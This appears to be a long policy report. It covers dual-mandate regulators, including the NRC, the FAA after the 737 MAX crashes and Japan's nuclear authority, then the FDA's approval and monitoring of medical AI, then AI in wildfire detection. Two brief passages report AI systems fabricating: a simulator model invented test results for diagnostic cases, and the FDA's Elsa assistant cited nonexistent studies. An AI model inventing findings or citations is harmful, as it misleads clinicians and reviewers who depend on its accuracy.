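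A year after the order, the NRC (2026) listed its "tangible results", including historic licensing firsts and an agency built for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this emphasis on what is easy to count. The agency says its safety requirements still apply and that it reviews every application independently. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that most people on either side misunderstand the NRC's legal independence. In November, however, the agency moved to narrow the work of its outside safety advisers. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the new rule would end the advisers' regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and their right to a reply within 90 days when they recommend a new regulation. It will probably take years of operating experience to show whether reactors approved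 under the new system are less safe.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a dual mandate from its creation in 1958. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics asked whether the FAA had let an airline's cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transportation secretary called for a review of the mandate.

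That October Congress passed a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties. But it kept "encouraging" and added new aviation technology to what the FAA was to encourage. Unlike with the AEC, Congress did not move any staff to another agency.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. Two new aircraft of that model then crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Before the first crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

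*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its wording is partly political, but its account of the software draws on the crash investigators' findings. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant aircraft could crash twice.

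The FAA's promotional duty had been gone for two decades, at least on paper, so something else must explain much of the failure. The agency depended on Boeing's knowledge and delegated many of its checks to employees on Boeing's payroll, at a time when Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main causes. The FAA delegates because it could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say over which employees Boeing may appoint to it. The FAA has since been tougher with Boeing, and it capped production of the 737 MAX after a panel blew out of a nearly new one in January 2024.

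### Offshore oil and Japan's nuclear regulator

The US Minerals Management Service had an even stronger reason to approve projects, because it collected billions of dollars a year from them in royalties and other payments. It leased seabed to oil companies and also regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission found that raising revenue had become the agency's main goal.

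The Interior Department broke the agency up within 18 months, giving revenue, leasing and safety to three separate offices. It also tightened the rules on well design and hired more inspectors. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations and enforcement.

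Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, a parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made. It found that regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cut off all electricity there, but had not made the operator fix the problem. The regulator had the information it needed and did too little with it, so lack of independence explains Fukushima better than it explains Three Mile Island.

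In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the economy ministry. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, but the law restricted transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that officials would not be judging the plans of their future bosses. The new authority can apply new standards to old reactors, which the NRC was reluctant to do before 1979. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath it. Separation seems to have changed more in Japan than in the American cases, perhaps because it came with new powers and career rules.

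In 2023 parliament weakened this separation in one respect by letting the economy ministry decide how long reactors may keep running. One of the authority's five commissioners had earlier voted against the related safety plan.

### The case for keeping the duties together

A regulator that thinks only about harm can also make bad decisions. If it counts each harm three times, its limit in the example above falls from 10% to 3.6%, and it refuses many products that would have done more good than harm. Medicines regulators are tempted to do this because the harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. The families of people killed by an approved drug can testify before a legislature, but patients who die while a good drug awaits approval seldom know it exists.

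In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. People who worry about regulatory capture would expect a regulator funded partly by industry fees to do worse. Japan's caution after the Fukushima accident also did harm. With reactors shut, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that this caused more than a thousand extra deaths in cold weather.

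These studies show that B can be large and that delay can cause deaths. They support telling a regulator to count those deaths. It can do so without a duty to make the industry grow, because a patient's death is a loss to the public whether or not any company makes a profit.

Expertise is a stronger reason for combining the duties. The few people who can judge a reactor or an AI model have often helped to build one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for separate jobs holds even when the workers are identical, so it leaves out the drawback of splitting a few specialists between two weak teams. Sharing staff is a possible compromise. Under guidance from January 2026, NRC staff can observe a developer's work with the Energy Department before the developer applies for a commercial licence. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman quoted by Camacho, called this a good thing but wondered whether the agency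 would still judge the designs for itself.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was designed both to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to inspect countries to check that they are not building weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes help with peaceful uses as an incentive for countries to take part. No country has to join, so the agency needs something to offer in return for inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency with a similar dual mandate.

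The bargain has drawbacks. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA help related to nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though countries that want weapons may be more likely to ask for such help. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency's inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA cannot punish violations itself and must refer them to the UN Security Council.

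The IAEA is a poor precedent for a national regulator that both promotes AI and prevents harm from it, because the IAEA does not license reactors. National regulators do that, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, negotiated under the IAEA's auspices, requires countries to separate them from bodies that promote nuclear energy. An international agency may have to promote a technology to get sovereign states to accept inspection, but a government does not need to offer companies the same bargain because it can compel them by law.

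### Where today's AI bodies stand

South Korea's ministry most closely resembles the early US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), since one minister is responsible for both promoting AI and preventing harm. The EU's AI Office is more like the AEC after 1961. It has separate units for safety, compliance and innovation, but they belong to the same department of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to catch up in AI.

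Britain placed its AI Security Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also had to attract AI investment. The institute can advise but cannot block a release, so the conflict between promoting AI and preventing harm is more likely to affect what the government does with its findings. British regulators also have a mild dual mandate. Since 2024, for example, the communications regulator Ofcom has had to consider economic growth in its decisions. Some governments openly favour promotion. Canada appointed its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May 2025, and within weeks he said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

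In the United States, CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is helping American companies. The Super Intelligence Force has to consider both the dangers of AI and the downsides of overregulating it. Neither licenses models, so in most cases the developer alone decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

A developer has a similar bias because it expects to earn much of the gain from a release but bear only part of any harm. If it would bear a third of the harm in the example, it accepts a risk of up to 25%, the same as the regulator that counts gains three times. If it would bear a tenth, it accepts up to 53%. Even a regulator with a dual mandate could therefore be an improvement where no public body can refuse a release.

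Even with the duties separated, dependence on the industry would remain a problem for such a regulator, as it was for the FAA. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, and they can hire away the officials who learn to test them. The AI Office may be the first of these bodies to face the conflict between promoting AI and preventing harm directly, because it can order a company to withdraw a model that European businesses already rely on.

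## Approving and monitoring AI in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software in the same centre as pacemakers and X-ray machines. Its review works best for a product that does one thing and stays the same, such as a program that marks possible strokes on brain scans. Companies now want to sell systems that talk with patients and change every few months.

### Which software the FDA reviews

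The FDA can review software only if it is a medical device, which broadly means that its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from this definition. To be excluded, a program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record, to support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently check the reasons for its advice.

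The stroke program is a medical device because it analyses scans. A program that reads a patient's list of medicines, warns the doctor of a dangerous combination and cites a source for the warning can meet all the conditions for exemption and be sold without review.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software. According to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the guidance describes software that the FDA could regulate but may choose not to, such as a program that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one makes medical sense. Under the 2022 guidance, giving a single recommendation counted against a program, because a doctor who sees only one option is more likely to follow it.

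Independent checking is the hardest condition to apply to AI that writes text. Such a program can generate a fluent explanation for any recommendation, but the explanation may not match how the program produced the recommendation. A doctor with a few minutes per patient can't look up every claim.

### Approval, updates and failure reports

A company with a new device usually takes the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. In 2018 Viz.ai took the De Novo route with a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes, and competitors could then use 510(k) by comparing their products with it.

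The American Hospital Association told the FDA that more than 96% of AI devices go through 510(k), according to 24x7, a trade magazine on hospital equipment. This route is fairly quick, but it seldom requires evidence that patients do better. A company can show that its program is as accurate as an older one even if nobody has shown that the older one helped patients.

A company that wants to change its program significantly normally has to apply again. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance what the company will change, how it will test each change and what result the program must reach. For instance, a plan for the stroke program could allow its maker to retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as the retrained program still finds 90% of the strokes in a set of scans reserved for testing. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020,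 years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, in most cases within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual doctors need not report anything. These rules work well enough for an infusion pump that stops, but a program that overlooks a stroke gives no sign that it has failed. The doctor sees an unmarked scan and, if the patient gets worse, may blame the disease. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues found in 2025 that the FDA had received only 943 reports about 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and that nearly all the reports were about a handful of products.

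### The record of approved devices

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the American Hospital Association had counted about 1,240 such devices roughly nine months earlier, most of them from the previous three years.

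Many of these devices went on sale with little public evidence. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation (tests on data from real patients) for 521 of them. They found none for 226, or 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. In 2025 Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

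A recall often means only a software fix, and a careful manufacturer may issue more recalls than a careless one. The 94% of devices without a recall may be safe, or nobody may have noticed their mistakes. The early timing of the recalls is more informative than their number, because it suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that testing before sale could have found.

### The Epic sepsis model

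One of the best-documented failures of medical AI is a sepsis model that never went through FDA review. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied the model, which scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of these stays. The model missed two thirds of these cases, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. One of the model's inputs was whether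 a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so doctors already suspected sepsis in some of the patients it flagged.

Epic replied that hospitals had to adjust the alert level to their own patients, and in 2022 it released a version that each hospital could train on its own records. In guidance issued that year, the FDA said that software that warns of sepsis is a medical device.

A different sepsis system did better. Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues studied it at five hospitals and reported in 2022 that patients were less likely to die if a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomised, and Saria had founded a company to sell the system. Still, the two results show that we can learn little about whether a product works from its task alone.

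### Evidence of benefit

The evidence is stronger for breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, researchers randomly assigned each mammogram either to the usual two radiologists or to an AI program that decided whether one radiologist was enough. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and had 44% less reading work. Final results in January 2026 showed no increase in cancers found between screenings, which suggests that the lighter workload did not come from missing dangerous tumours.

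A more ambitious system, MAI-DxO, uses AI models to work out a diagnosis step by step. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the doctors, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

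This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the system has to decide what to find out. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, another AI model held the case file and revealed findings only when asked. If the published case did not include a test, that model invented a plausible result.

No real patient depended on the answers, and the doctors couldn't consult specialists as they would in a hospital. The journal also picks cases because they are unusual. Most people who see a doctor have something minor, and a system that keeps looking for rare diseases could harm them. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, and a gap of 33 percentage points is too large to dismiss. But the Epic model also looked better in its developer's figures than at Michigan. A trial in working hospitals would show whether MAI-DxO keeps its lead there. If it does, each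 year of delay would leave many patients with a wrong diagnosis.

### Why generative AI is harder to review

MAI-DxO uses generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The stroke program answers one question, so a company can collect a thousand scans with known diagnoses and count the program's errors. But patients can ask a conversational system anything, in any words, and the same question may get two different answers. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that another company often supplies the underlying model and may update it after the device is on sale. The device maker may know little about how the supplier trained the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that errors can also look entirely credible.

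A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no device with generative AI by September 2026. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts one, an UpDoc product that holds conversations with patients between visits. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. Innolitics says the product's decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may be why the government does not count it.

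Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two programs that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. Both received a "breakthrough" designation in 2026, which gives their developers closer contact with the FDA during review but does not allow them to sell the programs.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions on how to regulate such devices. The FDA (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting medical products to market faster. It changes no rules, and Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

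The FDA would judge the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts: it may give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. The other is how much harm would follow if the output were wrong. Innolitics passes on several of the FDA's examples:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
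|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Tells someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of software that in effect tells a patient what to do. The FDA is also considering a higher rating for software that patients use themselves, because they are less able to notice a mistake. It would look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions.

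The FDA models testing before sale on the training of doctors. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge rather than test every possible case, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. A device would likewise go through "benchmarking", a large set of tests without patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, reports uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and works equally well for people with different accents. Missing an emergency would count as a failure, and so would sending everyone to hospital.

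The company would then have to confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. It could run the device on past cases, have trained actors play patients, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a real clinic but nobody sees its answers. Clinicians could also review its work on real cases. The riskiest devices might need a full clinical study. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician.

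The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a sample of an AI's abilities is a less reliable guide to the rest. A doctor who passes a hard exam can almost certainly do the easy parts of the job, because human abilities tend to be correlated, but AI can solve a rare case and then get a simple unit conversion wrong. A doctor's blind spot also affects only that doctor's patients, while one in an AI device is present at every hospital that buys it. Testing the finished device in realistic conditions, as the FDA plans to do, reduces the problem but can't remove it.

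The most important question the FDA raises is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval if the manufacturer monitored the device closely after sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring methods under consideration: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watching for a decline in performance. Model developers could also file confidential information about their models with the FDA, which device makers could refer to in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, so a developer could avoid disclosing problems by not filing.

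The FDA's small TEMPO pilot already goes further than the proposal by letting companies gather data from real use without first getting authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

The FDA may lack the power to put its ideas for regulating generative AI medical devices into practice. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether existing law allows them, and Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says they would almost certainly require new legislation. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, has circulated a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. He chairs the Senate's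 health committee, but Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

### How companies, doctors and patients responded

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, backs the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. Without such criteria, it argues, two companies could describe similar products differently, and a small change in wording could bring much heavier duties. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. A tool that collects points to raise at the next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose, and the FDA's second axis could account for that difference.

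The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it implies general, humanlike ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Those tasks are close to the ones on the FDA's own list, so the practical dispute is smaller than the disagreement over wording suggests. The dispute is partly over who writes the tests. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies closely involved, while the FDA has asked whether independent third parties could run some of the tests.

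Innolitics strongly supports checking medical AI products after they are sold instead of before, and argued for this at an FDA committee meeting in November 2024. It says that a study before launch covers one version of a product and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Innolitics' clients would save money under this plan, but Innolitics is right that such a study covers a single version.

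Doctors' groups have focused on who is to blame when care involving AI goes wrong. In October the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents that do clinical work. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. In November the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws that protect doctors who reject an AI tool's advice. They also want the seller to be liable if a defective tool harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

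In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring products after sale, patients called for more oversight and stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies said existing rules were enough, MedTech Dive reports. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also says sellers are responsible for keeping their products working, but told MedTech Dive that in her experience "that's not always happening".

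### How long it takes to notice a decline

Who does the monitoring matters a great deal, because a single hospital can seldom do it well. Suppose a program finds 90% of the patients who have a disease, a figure called its sensitivity, and this falls to 85%. The hospital wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

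n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If 2% of the patients have the disease, the hospital must check about 12,600 patients to find 252 cases. The table shows how long this takes if each hospital uses the program on 3,000 patients a year.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed | One hospital | 40 hospitals together |
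|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 250 | 12,600 | 4 years | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 80% | 70 | 3,400 | 14 months | 10 days |
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 4 months | 3 days |

One hospital would therefore notice a collapse in the program's accuracy within months but would need about four years to notice a modest decline. By then the program would have missed about 13 more patients there than it should have. The total would be about 500 across 40 hospitals that each monitored alone. By sharing their data, the hospitals could detect the decline after about 13 additional missed patients in total.

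Even these figures are optimistic. Counting the cases the program missed requires following up the patients it cleared, and many of them go to another hospital or never come back. In four years, a supplier can also replace the underlying model several times. Pooled data can hide a failure at a single hospital, caused for instance by an unusual scanner.

Repeating a benchmark test is much faster than monitoring a device in clinical use. A manufacturer that keeps 250 confirmed cases can run a new version on them in an afternoon. The test detects a change in the software but not in the patients or in how doctors use the device, so a manufacturer needs both methods.

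Accepting more uncertainty at approval is reasonable if monitoring detects a decline in a device's performance within weeks and the FDA can then withdraw the device quickly. Experience with drugs suggests that withdrawal can be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and required a further trial. In 2019 that trial found that the drug did not work, but the maker contested its removal and the FDA did not withdraw it until 2023. A company can switch off software faster than it can recall a drug, but it has the same reasons to resist. The FDA could reduce this risk by making approval expire unless the manufacturer delivers the promised data.

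### Monitoring in the European Union

The European Union already requires some of what the FDA is considering. Since 2021, every manufacturer of a medical device has had to keep a plan for collecting data on its product in use. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in minor incidents, even if no single incident would require a report. The FDA orders post-market studies only for selected devices.

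In the EU, private companies called notified bodies, rather than an EU agency, review most medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the one it uses. The public also has less access to incident reports than in the US. Anyone can search the FDA's database of them, whereas the EU made the first parts of its own database compulsory only in May 2026 and left incident reports for later. The AI Act's additional duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

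### The FDA's staff

More monitoring would require more FDA staff to review the results. In February 2025 the government dismissed hundreds of FDA employees, including specialists who reviewed AI devices, and within days asked many of the device reviewers to return. That April it cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs. The health department said the cuts would spare reviewers, but reviewers rely on colleagues who write policy, run databases and arrange expert meetings.

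Funding makes the problem worse because company fees pay for much of the review before sale, while work after sale depends more on money from Congress. Moving checks to after the sale would therefore make them rely on less secure funding. Congress has to renew the fees by the end of September 2027 and could let them pay for more monitoring.

The FDA also hopes that AI will save its staff time. According to ExecutiveGov, it introduced version 4.0 of Elsa, a generative AI assistant for reviewers, in May 2026. Employees told CNN in 2025 that an early version cited studies that did not exist. Elsa can help a reviewer summarise a long application, but someone still has to know enough to notice errors in the summary.

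### Health advice from general chatbots

No device regulator reviews the chatbots that most people use for health questions. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. According to MedTech Dive, the researcher William Agnew told an FDA committee that nearly a quarter of people who use such chatbots have used one for mental health, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

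A University of Oxford study shows why testing the model alone would not be enough. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. When the AI models were given the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used other sources such as a search engine. Users left out important details, and the models' replies mixed good advice with bad. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but most tests of medical AI still do not involve patients.

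Chatbots escape review because the legal definition of a medical device depends on what the maker intends. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version that can connect to a user's medical records, it said the product was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA does not have to accept such a statement, because its rules also let it infer a product's intended use from the design and marketing. It could therefore try to treat some health chatbots as devices without waiting for Congress. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Overseeing chatbots with no health features or health marketing would probably require a new law.

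## Running AI in forest fire management

AI is now used at every stage of forest fire management, from mapping which forests are likely to burn to planning evacuations. Fire agencies rely on it much more to spot smoke than to decide how to respond to a fire.

### Mapping hazard and forecasting fires

Hazard maps show how likely each area is to burn, and how fast and fiercely it would burn. Natural Resources Canada, a government department, makes them with a simulator called BurnP3+. The department and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, have trained a model to imitate the simulator's maps. BetaKit (2026) reports that the model runs 800 to 3,400 times faster than the simulator, depending on the hardware, and can map hazards within hours instead of months.

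One of the department's researchers called the model's results "imperfect approximations". The model learned from BurnP3+ simulations, so it inherits any mistakes in the simulator and adds some of its own. These errors are acceptable for deciding where to look first, because planners can still run the slow simulator on a small area before spending money there.

California's fire agency, CAL FIRE, is using AI to map buildings, evacuation routes and defensible space (the cleared ground around a building) across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). The agency needs to update such a map regularly, because an evacuation plan based on an outdated one could send people down a blocked road.

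Forecasters use AI mainly to improve the data that go into older models, such as estimates of how much vegetation there is to burn. In testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, Howard (2025, *Wildfire Management*) cites a study in which machine learning made a wildfire model's estimates 38% more accurate. She also warned that there is little historical data on extreme fires, so AI forecasts are likely to be least reliable for them. This is a serious weakness because the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) found that the most severe 2% of fires take more than 30% of the US Forest Service's yearly firefighting budget.

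### Detecting smoke and heat

The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,200 cameras, with CAL FIRE and other partners. Each camera turns full circle every two minutes, taking 12 pictures. Software from DigitalPath, a Californian company, searches the pictures for smoke. Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* reports that in 2024 the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's area, or 22%. They detected 636 fires, or 8% of the total, before anyone called 911.

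The cameras seem to have done better since then. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* reports that they detected 3,600 fires, more than half before a 911 call, but gives no period. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection*, says this took place within 12 months. That is plausible, because the network found about 2,900 fires in 2023 and 2024, and if 3,600 were a running total, it would have found very few since. If California has had about as many fires a year as in 2024, the cameras now detect nearly half of them, and about a quarter of all fires before a 911 call.

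Suppliers quote much higher figures. Pano AI, whose cameras Utah is testing, claims "over a 90% catch rate", according to KSL's *AI cameras now watching for wildfires in southwestern Utah*. This figure and CAL FIRE's 22% could both be right, because CAL FIRE's is a share of all fires, including those no camera could see, while a supplier may count only fires within view of its cameras. A buyer needs both numbers, because CAL FIRE's mostly reflects how much land the cameras cover, and the supplier's mostly reflects how good the software is.

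Cameras cannot see behind mountains or to the bottom of a canyon. Satellites can, but Howard explained that those fixed above one spot see little detail, while lower ones take more than an hour to pass over the same place again. In cities, residents with phones usually report a fire almost as soon as it starts, so cameras are most useful at night and in remote country. At 2:33 one July morning, a camera raised an alert near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento, before anyone had called. Crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 by 30 feet. No one knows how much damage they prevented, because many small fires would never have become large.

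### False alarms and human confirmation

If 1,000 cameras each check one image a minute, they make 1.44 million checks a day. If the software mistakes something else for smoke once in every 10,000 checks, it raises 144 false alarms a day. CAL FIRE's *Incidents* page listed 6,149 wildfires by mid-October 2026, or about 21 a day. If the cameras detect five of these a day, close to the daily rate in 2024, 5 of 149 alarms are real, or about 3%.

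The error rate in this example is invented, but real networks process even more images. ALERTCalifornia processes more than 7 million a day, according to Microsoft. At the same error rate, it would raise about 700 false alarms a day.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only if the software detects smoke in two images in a row. If the errors were independent, the software would misread both images once in 100 million checks, and the 1,000 cameras would raise a false alarm about every 69 days. But steam mistaken for smoke at 2:00 will probably be mistaken for smoke again at 2:01. If half of the errors recur in the next image, there will still be 72 false alarms a day. DigitalPath had to train its software to ignore steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal fields north of San Francisco. Making the software more cautious overall would cause it to miss more of the faint smoke that an early warning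 system most needs to catch.

Agencies therefore have people check the alarms. The Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* reports that all 21 of CAL FIRE's command centres receive the alerts and that trained staff review every one. If each check takes two minutes, the 149 daily alarms in the example require about five hours of work in total, with about seven alarms per centre. That is far less work than sending crews to 144 patches of fog or dust. Checking delays the response to a real fire by two minutes, which matters little if the camera detects the fire well before anyone calls to report it.

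More seriously, staff will sometimes dismiss a real fire. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. The table applies different rates of human error to the example.

| Who checks the alarms | Crews sent out for nothing, per day | Real fires dismissed, per year |
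|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 144 | 0 |
| Staff who reject 95% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 7 | 90 |
| Staff who reject 99% of false alarms and 30% of real ones | 1 or 2 | 550 |

If staff dismiss an alarm for a real fire, the growing smoke may set off another, or a neighbour may call. Duty officers also know where to look in the picture, so they should do better than Wolfe's volunteers. But the example shows how staff who see mostly false alarms could undo much of the cameras' benefit. If the software is nearly always right, staff may instead start approving alarms without looking. Airports deal with inattention by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. A fire agency could mix recordings of old fires into its alerts and count how many its staff catch.

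Staff who confirm the software's alerts cannot catch the fires it misses, because they see only what it reports. Fewer people now keep an independent watch. California had more than 600 lookout towers in the 1940s, but only 217 are left, and volunteers or staff regularly occupy about 50 of them.

### Dispatching crews, predicting spread and warning residents

Once staff confirm a fire, they have to decide what to send. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) describes research co-led by Léonard Boussioux at the University of Washington. His team's system predicts how several fires would develop with more or fewer crews, then recommends how to divide the crews among them. Any such system has to account for commanders sending the most crews to the worst fires. Otherwise, it could learn from past records that crews make fires bigger.

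Jason Fallon, head of intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that nobody knows yet how much this research will help. He gave the example of residents at the end of a road who have no cars and need help to evacuate. A dispatcher may know about them, but a model can't account for them unless someone has entered them in the data.

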